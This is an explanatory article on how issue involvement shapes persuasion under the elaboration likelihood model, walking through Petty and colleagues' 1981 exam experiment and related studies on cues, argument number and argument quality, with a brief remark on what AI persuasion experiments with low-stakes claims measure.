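# Issue involvement in persuasion experiments, and what AI persuasion tests on weakly held claims measure

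## What is issue involvement, and why should it change how people are persuaded?

Issue involvement is the degree to which a person expects an issue to affect their own life. In the late 1970s, experiments by social psychologists began to suggest that it changes what persuades people. People with a stake in an issue seemed to respond mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those without one seemed to respond more to surface features, such as the speaker's standing. The best-known explanation is the elaboration likelihood model of the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo.

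Suppose a company plans to move its staff pension scheme to a new provider and sends every employee a memo in favour of the move. The memo, signed by a professor of finance, gives several reasons, including lower yearly fees and a wider choice of funds. One employee expects to stay with the firm until she retires, while another is leaving next month and will take his savings with him. Neither had thought about pension providers before reading the memo, so the main relevant difference between them is their involvement.

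An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, in this case how favourably each reader views the move. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, use "persuasion" to mean the shaping of an attitude by a message or other information. An argument is a piece of information that bears on the merits of the proposal, such as the figure for the fees. A cue is a feature that can sway a reader who never weighs the arguments, such as the professor's signature or the memo's length. In advertising, the cue may be a celebrity endorser. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, compared sports celebrities with average citizens as endorsers of a product. Cues and arguments can overlap, since a professor's backing may itself be a fair reason to believe the figures.

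### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo developed the model to explain contradictory findings. As they recount in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), nearly every factor that researchers had studied increased persuasion in some situations, reduced it in others and sometimes made no difference. Even the expertise of the source, which one would expect to help, had produced all three results. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that a factor's effect depends on how much the audience is thinking about the message.

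Petty and Cacioppo call that thinking elaboration. A person who elaborates checks the arguments against what she already knows, works out their implications and decides on the merits. Elaboration varies along a continuum, from no thought about the arguments to scrutiny of every one. They illustrate the range with a tax plan from the US Treasury Secretary. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates his own taxes under the new rules. Another supports the plan because he trusts the Secretary, or rejects it because he opposes any tax increase.

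Where someone falls on the continuum depends on motivation and ability. Involvement is one source of motivation. Another is need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and engages in effortful thinking, as measured by a questionnaire. Ability depends on factors such as knowledge of the topic, freedom from distraction and the clarity of the message. Extensive elaboration requires both motivation and ability. The employee who is staying may badly want to judge the pension move, but if the memo consists of actuarial tables she cannot read, she may still rely on the professor's signature.

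The two ends of the continuum are the model's two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people change their attitudes because they think about the merits of the arguments. On the peripheral route, they change them because of a cue, without scrutinizing the arguments. The peripheral route can still involve a good deal of thought. For example, a listener may reason that a speaker must be honest because he is arguing against his own interests. Petty and Cacioppo class the resulting change as peripheral because the listener thought about the speaker and did not examine the arguments. They compare the listener's reasoning with the tactics of a student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam and avoids option "a" because it is seldom correct.

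They expect a trade-off between the routes, with cues carrying less weight the more closely people scrutinise arguments. They also expect attitudes formed through the central route to last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to opposing messages. Two employees might therefore give the pension move the same rating today, but only one of them might still hold that view in a month.

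*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) gives two reasons why a stake in the issue should push people towards the central route. The first is motivation. Weighing arguments is hard work, and nobody has time to do it for every message, so it makes sense to save the effort for issues where a mistaken opinion would have serious consequences. The second is that people have usually thought before about things that affect them, so they have more knowledge for judging a new argument. This reason largely doesn't apply when experimenters decide at random who will have a stake, because both groups then start with the same knowledge, which leaves mostly motivation.

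Wanting to get an answer right is different from wanting a particular answer. In an example from Petty and Cacioppo, a couple choosing their first mortgage want the best loan and do not mind which bank it comes from, so they are likely to compare the offers fairly. Parents who wonder whether their children are delinquents would hate for the answer to be yes, so their thinking is more likely to be biased toward no.

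The model therefore doesn't predict whether involved people are generally easier or harder to persuade. Petty and Cacioppo expect involvement to increase persuasion when the arguments are strong and decrease it when they are weak. Tormala and Rucker explain that an older account, social judgment theory, predicts that the more involved people are, the less a message that conflicts with their view will move them. But that theory was concerned more with an attitude's place in a person's self-image than with any practical stake.

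### How researchers infer the route

Experimenters can't observe which route a person takes, only the rating the person gives, and that rating looks the same whether the fees or the signature led to it. Asking people is of limited use, since they may be unaware that a cue affected them. Experimenters therefore vary the arguments and the cue separately to see which of them changes the ratings, and for whom.

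Researchers could give half the employees a memo with strong arguments for the new provider and the other half a memo with weak ones. The strong memo should be much more persuasive than the weak one among employees who weigh the arguments, but the gap should be smaller among those who don't, because the two memos will look much alike to them. The researchers could also tell half of each group that the professor wrote the memo and the other half that a high-school class did. The supposed author should make more difference to employees who have no stake, the reverse of the pattern for argument strength.

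The result to look for is an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The following averages, on an 11-point scale of agreement, are invented:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Margin | Expert source | Non-expert source | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Low involvement | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

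The interaction between involvement and argument quality is the difference between two margins: 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0. For source expertise it is 0.4 − 2.0 = −1.6. We would expect these opposite signs if people with a stake lean towards the central route and people without one lean towards the peripheral route. Either interaction alone would be weaker evidence. For example, the small margin between strong and weak arguments among uninvolved employees could mean that they ignored the memo altogether, but their response to the source rules this out.

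Average agreement is 6.0 in both rows of the table. An experimenter who recorded only how much each group's opinion changed would find no difference between the groups and could not tell what had persuaded either one.

Petty and colleagues found this pair of interactions among undergraduates in 1981. According to Handley and Runnion (2011), researchers came to accept an effect of argument quality on attitudes as evidence of effortful thinking. This inference holds only if a careless reader would notice no difference between the strong and weak messages.

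### Strong arguments, weak arguments and listed thoughts

To meet that condition, researchers write a pool of arguments for one proposal and, before the experiment, ask a separate group of people to think about them carefully. An argument counts as strong if it provokes mainly favourable thoughts and weak if it provokes mainly unfavourable ones.

Petty and Briñol (2008) emphasise in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that both sets of arguments must support the same side. If the weak message opposed the proposal, even someone who caught only the conclusion would react differently to the two versions, so the difference would not show whether people had scrutinised the arguments. In the 1981 experiment, both messages called for a comprehensive exam for final-year students. Each developed eight arguments at the same length, so people could not tell them apart by the number of arguments,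 and people in the pretest found them equally easy to follow. The strong version relied on evidence, such as a recovery in standardised test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a story about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

Argument quality in this research therefore means how a particular audience reacted to the arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) calls this definition empirical. Under it, a fallacy that pleased the pretest group would count as a strong argument. This does little harm when researchers use the arguments only to detect thinking, but it matters more if someone wants to conclude that involved people reason well.

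A second measure is thought listing. After the message, participants spend a few minutes writing down what went through their minds, and judges sort the entries into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. If people weighed the arguments, strong messages should prompt mostly favourable thoughts and weak messages mostly unfavourable ones, and the balance of each person's thoughts should match their attitude. Petty and Cacioppo reported in 1979 that thoughts and attitudes matched more closely when the issue was personally important.

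Memory for the message is a weak test because people can learn a message without accepting it, and can change their attitudes without learning the details, as Petty and Briñol point out. Early theorists had assumed that persuasion depended on learning what a message contained. But in the 1981 experiment, the number of arguments students recalled was almost unrelated to their agreement, with correlations of 0.05 for the strong message and −0.09 for the weak one. Thought listing also has a weakness, because people list their thoughts after the message, and a reader who simply trusted the professor can make up reasons when asked. It is more convincing when argument quality also affects agreement.

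### One variable, several roles

So far the expert has served only as a cue, but in the full model any feature of a message or its source can act as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much people think and in which direction. Which role it plays depends largely on how much people are already thinking.

When people think little about a message, an expert source raises agreement whatever the quality of the arguments. When relevance is moderate or unclear, the source can affect whether people decide the message deserves their attention. Priester and Petty (1995, reviewed by Petty and Briñol) found that people read more carefully when they had reason to doubt a source's trustworthiness than when the source was clearly trustworthy. When people think hard, a source's expertise can bias their thoughts. Chaiken and Maheswaran showed this in 1994 with a message that was neither clearly strong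 nor clearly weak. Expertise changed how favourably participants thought about the message if they were thinking hard, but it worked as a simple cue for those who considered the topic unimportant and did not change their thoughts about the message.

A credible source can even make a weak message less persuasive. Tormala, Briñol and Petty gave participants a strong or a weak message in favour of a new pain reliever, and only afterwards told them that it came from either a federal agency that researches medical products or a class report by a 14-year-old. Attributing the message to the agency rather than the student made attitudes more favourable when the message was strong and less favourable when it was weak. The researchers' explanation is that people are more confident in their own reactions when they believe the information was credible, and reactions to the weak message were mostly negative.

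So a finding that an expert source increased agreement does not by itself show that people took the peripheral route. With several roles to choose from, a theorist can find one to fit almost any result after the fact. The model makes firm predictions only where researchers set the level of thinking beforehand, for example by assigning people to high or low involvement. Shelly Chaiken developed a parallel theory, the heuristic-systematic model. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) explains that people can think a message through, apply learned rules such as "experts know best", or do both at once.

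The choice of topic can therefore affect an experiment's results. Persuasion researchers had long used messages with little personal relevance. Petty and colleagues suspected that this was why so many studies had stressed the influence of the source and paid so little attention to arguments.

Many experiments on AI persuasion also use claims that participants care little about, partly because this limits the harm if the AI succeeds. According to the classic account, cues should matter most for such claims, but an AI in conversation can also produce a great many arguments. It is therefore unclear whether participants who change their minds in these experiments are moved by the strength of the arguments, by cues, or by both.

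## What happened when students were told that a policy would or would not affect them?

To find out whether having a stake in an issue changes what persuades people, experimenters need two groups that differ only in their stake. People whose circumstances already differ may differ in other ways too. In the pension example, the employee who is leaving may also be younger than the one who is staying, or know less about pensions, and either difference could explain why the memo affects them differently.

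In their 1983 advertising study, Petty and colleagues reviewed the methods earlier researchers had used. Some had compared existing groups, whose members also differed in how extreme their views were and how much they knew. Others had given involved and uninvolved people messages on different issues, so any other difference between the issues could have produced the result. Others had compared media but disagreed about whether television or print was more involving.

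Apsler and Sears (1968) avoided these problems in *Warning, personal involvement, and attitude change*. They gave students a case for changing university regulations. Some students believed the change would take effect while they were still enrolled, and others believed it would come after they had graduated. The proposal was the same for everyone, and the experimenters decided who would have a stake in it.

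Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, trace the method's later popularity to Petty and Cacioppo, who used it repeatedly from 1979 onwards. In some experiments, they told students that the change would happen either at the students' own university or at a distant one. In others, they said it would happen either the next year or in ten years.

### Visiting hours and compulsory exams

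Petty and Cacioppo's first 1979 experiment concerned the hours during which men and women could visit each other's dormitories. Students received a message calling for a change in these hours, either at their own university or at another college they knew little about. Half of the students received a message that matched their existing view, and the other half received one that opposed it. Visiting hours were a good topic because, as Johnson and Eagly point out, they affected students' social lives and their ability to balance socializing with studying.

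People usually find more to say for a view they share than for one they reject, so a student's existing opinion roughly predicts whether her thoughts will favor a proposal, though this varies from student to student. In the second experiment, Petty and Cacioppo influenced students' thoughts more directly by varying the arguments. The new proposal would require undergraduates to pass a comprehensive exam, which students generally opposed. It again applied either to their own university or to a distant one, and the message supported it with either strong or weak arguments.

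Whether involvement raised or lowered agreement depended on the strength of the arguments. When the arguments were strong, students whose own university was considering the exam had more favourable thoughts and agreed with the proposal more than students who heard about the distant university. When the arguments were weak, the involved students had more unfavourable thoughts and agreed less.

An example with invented numbers shows how one cause can have both effects. Suppose that three out of every four thoughts about the strong message are favourable, and three out of every four about the weak message are unfavourable. A student with no stake has four thoughts about the message, and a student with a stake has eight. With strong arguments, the uninvolved student has three favourable thoughts and one unfavourable, a balance of +2, and the involved student has six and two, a balance of +4.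 With weak arguments, the balances are −2 and −4. Involvement only doubles the amount of thinking, but this moves students further towards the proposal when the arguments are strong and further away from it when they are weak.

The experiments had not separated motivation from ability. Students know more about their own campus than about a distant one, so those with a stake may have been better able to judge the arguments, as well as more motivated to do so. The experiments had also tested the prediction about arguments but not the one about cues.

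The evidence on cues was weaker. Earlier experiments by Johnson and Scileppi in 1969 and by Rhine and Severance in 1970 had found that a source's credibility mattered more when involvement was low, but Rhine and Severance had used different issues for high and low involvement. In 1980 Shelly Chaiken found that the likability of the source mattered more to uninvolved people and the content of the message mattered more to involved people, but she had varied the content by changing the number of arguments, which can act as a cue.

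### The 1981 experiment

Petty and colleagues tested both predictions at once. Their participants were 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who received extra credit in an introductory psychology course. They came in groups of 3 to 16, and each student listened to a recording over headphones in a separate cubicle, so the experimenters could run every version of the experiment in a single session if enough students turned up.

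The students did not know that the experiment was about persuasion. They read that the university was reassessing its academic programmes and that the new chancellor had asked various people and groups for policy statements. The campus radio station might broadcast these statements, and the psychology department was helping by having students rate their sound quality. This story gave the students a reason to listen without being asked to judge the arguments. It also let the experimenters ask for opinions about the exam, since they could explain that a listener's own views might affect the ratings.

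In every recording, the same man argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The experimenters varied three things.

- **Involvement.** Half of the students read that the chancellor wanted recommendations for changes to make the following year. The other half read that the changes would take effect in ten years. Everyone was thinking about the same university, so the two groups had the same knowledge of it.
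- **Source.** Half learned that the recording came from a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under the chairmanship of a Princeton professor of education. The other half learned that a class at a local high school had prepared the report.
- **Argument quality.** Half heard eight strong arguments and half heard eight weak ones. The experimenters adapted both sets from an earlier study, which had labelled the weak set "very weak".

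Crossing three factors with two levels each (a 2 × 2 × 2 design) gives eight combinations, with about 18 students in each.

After the recording, students rated the exam on four 9-point scales, such as good to bad and foolish to wise, and marked their agreement with the proposal on an 11-point scale. Petty and colleagues converted both measures to standard scores and averaged them. A standard score gives a person's distance from the overall average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. A score of 0.5 means that a student was about half a standard deviation more favourable to the exam than the average participant.

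### Did the students notice the differences?

After the students gave their opinions, the experimenters asked them three questions, each on an 11-point scale, to check whether they had taken in what they were told.

Students who heard the strong arguments rated their quality at 8.9 on average, compared with 4.5 for the weak ones. The source had a much smaller effect. Students rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 when he supposedly represented the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 when he represented a high-school class. The arguments affected this rating more than the source did. It averaged 7.6 among students who heard strong arguments and 4.9 among those who heard weak ones. Although the question asked students to set aside how they felt about what the author said, they seem to have judged him partly by his arguments.

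As a check on involvement, the experimenters asked students how likely it was that the university would introduce the exams while they were still there. Students in the high-involvement groups gave an average answer of 5.5, slightly below the middle of a scale from 1 ("not very likely") to 11 ("very likely"). Students in the low-involvement groups averaged 2.7.

Students in the "high involvement" groups believed only that an exam might come, and the experiment compared them with students who thought it improbable. Accounts of the experiment often leave this out. A middling chance of being affected was apparently enough to change how students responded, but the experiment did not test how people respond when a policy is certain to affect them or when far more is at stake. Petty and Cacioppo themselves later acknowledged that the pattern might not hold where personal interests are very intense.

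### What moved each group

The averages for the eight groups were as follows. The last row is for a separate set of students who heard no message.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| High involvement, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High involvement, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low involvement, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Low involvement, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |
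| No message | −0.18 | −0.18 |

We average over the two sources to find the effect of the arguments. For students with a stake, the average is (0.64 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.625 with the strong message and (−0.38 − 0.58) / 2 = −0.48 with the weak one, a difference of about 1.11. For students without a stake, the averages are 0.14 and −0.195, a difference of about 0.34. The quality of the arguments therefore made roughly three times as much difference to students who might have to sit the exam.

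To find the effect of the source, we average over the two messages instead. Among students with a stake, the average is (0.64 − 0.38) / 2 = 0.13 for the expert source and (0.61 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.015 for the non-expert source, a difference of about 0.12. Among students without a stake, who would have graduated long before any exam arrived, the averages are 0.325 and −0.38, a difference of about 0.71, which is about six times as large.

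Both interactions were statistically significant. The test statistic, F, compares the variation that a factor accounts for with the variation among people who received the same treatment. In an experiment of this size, chance alone would produce an F above about 3.91 only 5% of the time. F was 6.05 for the interaction between involvement and argument quality, and 3.92 for the interaction between involvement and source expertise. The second result is barely significant, and the eight groups had only about 18 students each, so confidence in this influential finding depends largely on whether other researchers have obtained the same pattern.

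For students with a stake, the effect of argument quality was more than nine times that of the source, but this ratio depends on the materials. Petty and colleagues chose arguments that were very far apart in quality. If they had compared strong arguments with mediocre ones, the effect of argument quality would probably have been smaller, and a more impressive expert or a less credible amateur might have increased the effect of the source. Comparing the effect of one factor across the two groups of students is safer, because both groups heard the same recordings and read the same descriptions of the source.

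The students without a stake may not have ignored the arguments altogether either. They were 0.34 more favourable after the strong message than after the weak one. This difference was not significant, but with so few students it is compatible with a modest real effect as well as with none. The gap between strong and weak arguments was 0.52 among students who heard the non-expert source and 0.15 among those who heard the expert. Petty and colleagues found no significant three-way interaction, so the difference between these gaps may well be noise, and it is weak evidence that an expert's name made uninvolved students stop listening to the arguments.

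The recall test counts against another possibility, that students without a stake hardly heard the message. At the end of the session, students had four minutes to write down as many arguments as they could remember. On average they recalled 4.2 of the eight strong arguments and 3.2 of the weak ones, and involvement did not significantly affect the number. The two groups seem to have taken in about the same amount but used it differently.

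### Students who heard no message

All of these effects are differences between students who heard different versions of the recording, so they cannot show how far anyone moved from the opinion they would have had without hearing it. The paper's reviewers raised this point, and about two years after the main experiment Petty and colleagues surveyed another 18 students from the same course. These students gave their views on a list of campus issues without hearing any message. The exam was fifth on the list so that it would not attract special attention.

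Half of the surveys set the exam for next year and half for ten years away. The answers did not differ significantly between the two versions, but with about nine students per version, only a very large difference would have been detected. The two-year delay is also a weakness, since campus opinion could have shifted in that time. Petty and colleagues compared the new answers with some they had collected around the time of the main experiment and found no significant change.

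Students who heard no message averaged −0.18. Students with a stake who heard strong arguments averaged 0.82 higher than that if the source was expert and 0.79 higher if it was not. Of the eight groups that heard a message, only these two differed significantly from the students who heard none.

Among students without a stake, those who heard the expert source were 0.58 higher with strong arguments and 0.43 higher with weak ones, but neither difference was significant. Those who heard the non-expert source were only 0.06 higher with strong arguments and were 0.46 lower with weak ones. Students with a stake who heard weak arguments from the non-expert source were also lower, by 0.40. Petty and colleagues suggested that students with a stake were rejecting the arguments and students without one were rejecting the source, but they offered this as speculation because neither drop was significant.

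So the source effect of 0.71 among uninvolved students has two parts. Compared with students who heard no message, those who heard the expert averaged 0.51 higher, and those who heard the high-school class averaged 0.20 lower, which accounts for about a quarter of the effect. The expert may well have persuaded some of the uninvolved students, since a rise of half a standard deviation is not trivial and the groups were too small to detect it reliably. But the experiment established only that uninvolved students responded differently to the two sources, which is a weaker claim than that a cue will readily persuade people who have no stake.

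Shorter accounts tend to omit this comparison. The caption of a Macmillan textbook figure, *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, gives the usual summary that the arguments had more impact than the source when relevance was high, and less when it was low. It also describes bars above the horizontal axis as agreement with the message and bars below it as disagreement. But if the bars show Petty and colleagues' standardized scores, zero marks the average participant's opinion, not a neutral one. A group could score well above zero and still oppose the exam, only less firmly than the others.

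### Why a stake might have this effect

Petty and colleagues attributed the result mainly to motivation, because both groups had the same prior knowledge. They added that an opinion based on the arguments is easier to defend if someone challenges it. When little depends on the issue, people may care less about being right than about saving effort or making a good impression, and going along with a respected commission serves either purpose.

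But Petty and colleagues did not entirely rule out a difference in ability. Learning that a proposal will affect you may bring to mind what you know about yourself, such as how you cope with exams or when you hope to graduate, and this could help you see what an argument implies. A student who expects to leave before the proposal takes effect has the same knowledge but less reason to use it. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from an increase in effort, because both would make involved students more sensitive to the quality of the arguments.

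Another experiment, which Petty and Cacioppo published with Martin Heesacker in 1981, gives some support to the emphasis on thinking. It found that putting arguments as rhetorical questions made listeners think more about the message when the issue had little relevance to them, but disrupted their thinking when the issue mattered to them. Petty and colleagues expected other factors, such as sharing the job of evaluating a message with other people, to shift listeners between the two routes as well.

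Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, two leading attitude theorists, had complained that the field neglected what messages said. They were convinced that a persuader would gain far more by improving the content than by making the source more credible or attractive. Petty and colleagues replied that this was true only in some circumstances.

Their figures show how the habit of testing messages with little personal relevance could exaggerate the importance of the source. If they had run only the ten-year half of the experiment, they would have found an effect of 0.71 for the source and 0.34 for the arguments, and might have concluded that the source matters about twice as much. With only the next-year half, they would have found 0.12 for the source and 1.11 for the arguments, and might have dismissed the source altogether. They also warned against that second mistake, because people encounter many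 messages about matters that will never affect them.

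## Where is the line between a cue and an argument?

In the 1981 experiment, the Carnegie Commission's name was the cue and the eight reasons for the exam were the arguments. Other features, such as the number of reasons, are harder to classify. A long list gives a careful reader more to weigh, but it may also impress someone who notices only its length.

### Many reasons or good reasons

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, used the number of arguments to represent a message's content and the speaker's likability as the cue. Her first analysis covered 183 students at the University of Massachusetts, who read an interview with a university administrator. He gave either two or six arguments, either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for switching the university from two terms a year to three. Earlier in the interview, he had either praised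 undergraduates as responsible and mature or complained that they were neither.

The students expected to return for a second session, where some would discuss the topic of the interview and the rest would discuss a different one. Neither proposal was more likely to affect one group than the other, so the students' stake was the prospect of having to defend an opinion.

Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments changed opinions by about 1.7 points more than two arguments did, on a 15-point scale. The likable speaker's advantage was only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Among the other students, likability made a difference of 1.4 points, and the number of arguments made a difference of 0.8 points, which could also be due to chance.

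Finding a significant effect in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ, even though the results resemble the pattern that Petty and colleagues found a year later. Chaiken tested the interactions directly, and neither was significant. Chance alone would produce differences that large about a quarter of the time.

Her other measures give the idea more support. Involved students spent longer reading and remembered more of the arguments. Their opinion change also correlated more strongly with how favourable their thoughts about the message were (0.41, against 0.20 for uninvolved students). About ten days later, an experimenter telephoned the students, pretending to conduct a campus survey. The involved students' opinions had hardly moved, while the likable speaker's effect on uninvolved students had shrunk from 2.59 points to 1.65.

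Chaiken's second experiment did produce a significant interaction. She told 80 students in Toronto about a possible change to three terms, which some heard might come in 1981 and others in 1985. The 1985 group changed their opinions by 4.68 points after one argument from a likable speaker and by 2.18 after five from an unlikable one. The 1981 group changed theirs by 2.78 and 3.73, a difference that could be chance. But because the likable speaker always gave one argument and the unlikable speaker always gave five, the experiment cannot separate the effect of likability from the effect of the number of arguments.

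Petty and colleagues raised the more basic objection that the number of arguments can itself be a cue. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* illustrates this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of "20 reasons" to prefer the brand. Smokers over fifty might study the list for information about their health. A teenager who doesn't smoke might think only that there seems to be a lot to say for the brand. The scenery can also be either a cue or an argument. It is a pleasant cue for an older non-smoker, but a teenage smoker who wants to look rugged may see the brand's image as the main point in its favour.

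Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe how people might learn to treat a case's length as a sign of its strength if the strong cases they have seen were usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones. This makes many findings ambiguous. In a mock-trial study described by the Rotman School of Management, participants read one, four or seven arguments from each side, and each side did better the more arguments it had. The participants may have weighed every argument, or they may only have noticed which side had more.

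To separate these possibilities, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) varied the number and quality of arguments independently. Students read three or nine arguments for a comprehensive exam, all strong or all weak, and the exam was due the next year or in ten years. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) quotes examples of the strong and weak arguments. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam. One weak argument compared testing graduate students but not undergraduates to racial discrimination.

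Readers who only count arguments should be more persuaded by nine than by three, whatever their quality. If readers judge the quality of the arguments, nine strong ones should persuade them more than three, but nine weak ones should only give them more to object to. According to Weaver and colleagues, students who would never face the exam were more persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three strong ones, while the reverse was true for students who might face it the next year.

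Adding weak arguments can even make a strong case less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues cite the pilot study for the 1984 experiment and a 1996 study by Friedrich and colleagues, in which three strong arguments were sometimes more persuasive alone than with three weak ones added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader scores each strong argument 8 out of 10 and each weak one 2. The weak arguments help if she judges the case by its total score, which rises from 24 to 30, but hurt if she judges it by the average, which falls from 8 to 5. They also help if she only counts arguments, because there are now six instead of three.

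An absurd argument could also do harm by making the writer look foolish, so Weaver and colleagues tested additions that were sensible but less compelling. They showed students who wanted to be fit either a website's ten reasons to exercise or only the three strongest. Students with a high need for cognition rated their likelihood of exercising at about 5.0 out of 7 after three reasons and 3.7 after ten. Those with a low need for cognition gave ratings of 4.2 after three and 4.6 after ten, though that difference could be chance. The analysis covered only 54 students and the interaction was barely significant, so it modestly supports the idea that the same additions can make a message less persuasive to one audience and more persuasive to another.

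The number of arguments doesn't always matter, either. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, students voted on questions for their own final exam, so they had a real stake. Nine arguments of moderate quality were not significantly more persuasive overall than three.

An effect of the number of arguments is therefore hard to interpret unless the experiment also varies their quality. The same is true of an effect of information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation.

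### Choosing a cue that is only a cue

Petty and Cacioppo had the opposite problem in a 1980 study of shampoo advertisements, where the endorsers' attractiveness was meant as a cue but seems to have worked as an argument. They varied how attractive the endorsers were and expected this to matter mainly to students who could not buy the shampoo locally, but it mattered just as much to students who could. Petty and colleagues later explained in their 1983 advertising study that the endorsers' hair may have been visible evidence that the shampoo worked.

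The 1983 study used disposable razors instead, with endorsers who were either famous or unknown. In a pretest, most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to the merits of a razor, although they liked the celebrities better. In the experiment, 160 Missouri undergraduates looked through a booklet of 12 advertisements, the sixth of which was for a fictitious razor called "Edge".

The researchers gave half the students a stake by telling them that they could choose a disposable razor as a gift and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge would be tested only on the East Coast. Some advertisements showed endorsements from a golfer and a tennis player, and others showed endorsements from unknown residents of Bakersfield, California. The strong advertisement claimed, among other things, that Edge gave twice as many close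 shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak one said that the razor floated and came in various colours.

Students rated the razor on scales from −4 to +4, with these averages:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Margin | Celebrities | Unknown endorsers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 1.89 | −1.23 | 3.12 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Low involvement | 1.41 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.53 | 0.42 | 1.11 |

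Both interactions were significant, and the one for argument quality was far clearer than in the 1981 study. The razor study therefore repeats the basic pattern with a different topic, a printed message and a cue that carries almost no information about the product.

Students without a stake still responded to the arguments, by a significant margin of 0.86 that was not much smaller than the effect of the celebrities. The celebrities made these students like the razor more, but when the researchers asked how likely students were to buy it, only the quality of the arguments made a significant difference.

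### What makes an argument strong?

The razor advertisements also show how loosely these experiments use "strong" and "weak". An argument can be weak because its evidence is poor or because hardly anyone cares about its claim. The claim that a plastic razor can float is weak only for the second reason, since nobody would doubt it.

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, object that argument quality mixes how likely it seems that the proposal will have the stated effect (argument strength) with how desirable that effect would be (argument valence). They draw on Fishbein and Ajzen's account, in which a person's attitude depends on the likelihood of each consequence multiplied by its value to that person.

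Suppose a student reads an argument that the exam would raise graduates' salaries. She thinks there is a 50% chance of this and values it at +3, so the argument contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to her attitude. With poor evidence, she might put the chance at only 20%, and the contribution would fall to 0.6. If the argument were instead that the exam would make students more anxious, which she values at −2, equally good evidence would make the contribution 0.5 × −2 = −1.0. In Petty and Cacioppo's pretests, both changes would count as a loss of quality, because both make readers' thoughts less favourable.

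Areni and Lutz asked participants to judge how desirable and how likely the outcomes in the original exam arguments seemed. The strong and weak arguments differed in desirability but not in likelihood. A student can recognize more anxiety as a bad outcome without checking any evidence, and a student who may have to sit the exam has more reason to mind. Part of the effect of involvement in the classic experiments could therefore come from students caring more about the outcomes, with little extra scrutiny of the reasoning.

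*A Normative And Empirical Approach* tested the same materials against a standard that did not depend on students' reactions. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, took 18 of the original arguments and asked standard critical questions about each, such as whether something else could explain a rise in grades. The answers counted against the weak arguments 25% of the time and the strong ones 3% of the time. The judges found the weak arguments worse on likelihood as well as desirability. So the strong arguments were better reasoned, though participants in Areni and Lutz's study seem not to have noticed.

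The same work included an experiment with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen, which kept the promised benefits constant and varied only how well they were supported. In one weak version, grades had risen by 34% after a university introduced an oral exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. Students were no less favourable to the exam after reading the flawed arguments, even when their own university was supposedly considering it. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts they listed mentioned a flaw. With 15 students per group and only a small difference in reported involvement, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on attitudes. The listed thoughts are better evidence that students overlooked the flaws.

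Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken also varied the two dimensions separately, along with involvement, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Messages with more desirable outcomes were more persuasive. Greater sensitivity to "argument quality" may therefore mean that people have noticed how they would benefit from the proposal, rather than that they are reasoning well about evidence.

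*A Normative And Empirical Approach* sets out a different complaint, from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. If strong arguments are by definition those that please people who think about them, it is hardly a discovery that they persuade people who think. If an experiment fails to find this, researchers can always blame the materials. This is a fair criticism of one part of the theory. But the definition does not guarantee that a stake in the issue will make people think more or reduce the influence of an expert source, so the experiments could still have contradicted the theory on both points.

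The 1981 messages also differed in appearance, because only the strong one relied on statistics. Listeners might have taken the statistics as a sign of serious research without asking whether they proved anything, and the statistics would then have worked as a cue. This could explain some of the small effect of argument quality on students without a stake. It does not explain the whole result well, because a cue should have affected those students most, whereas argument quality had a larger effect on students with a stake.

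### Are there really two routes?

In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson (1999) went further and denied that cues and arguments persuade in different ways. Their alternative, the unimodel, treats both as evidence from which people draw conclusions by if-then reasoning. In the pension example, one employee might favor the move because a plan with lower fees is better and the new provider charges lower fees. Another might favor it because finance professors are usually right about pensions and a finance professor supports the move.

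Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller. A particular caplet may contain a larger dose than a particular tablet, but at equal doses the form makes no difference. They argue that the effect of a piece of evidence depends on how relevant it seems, how long and complex it is, and when it appears. People with little motivation will use whatever evidence is easy to process.

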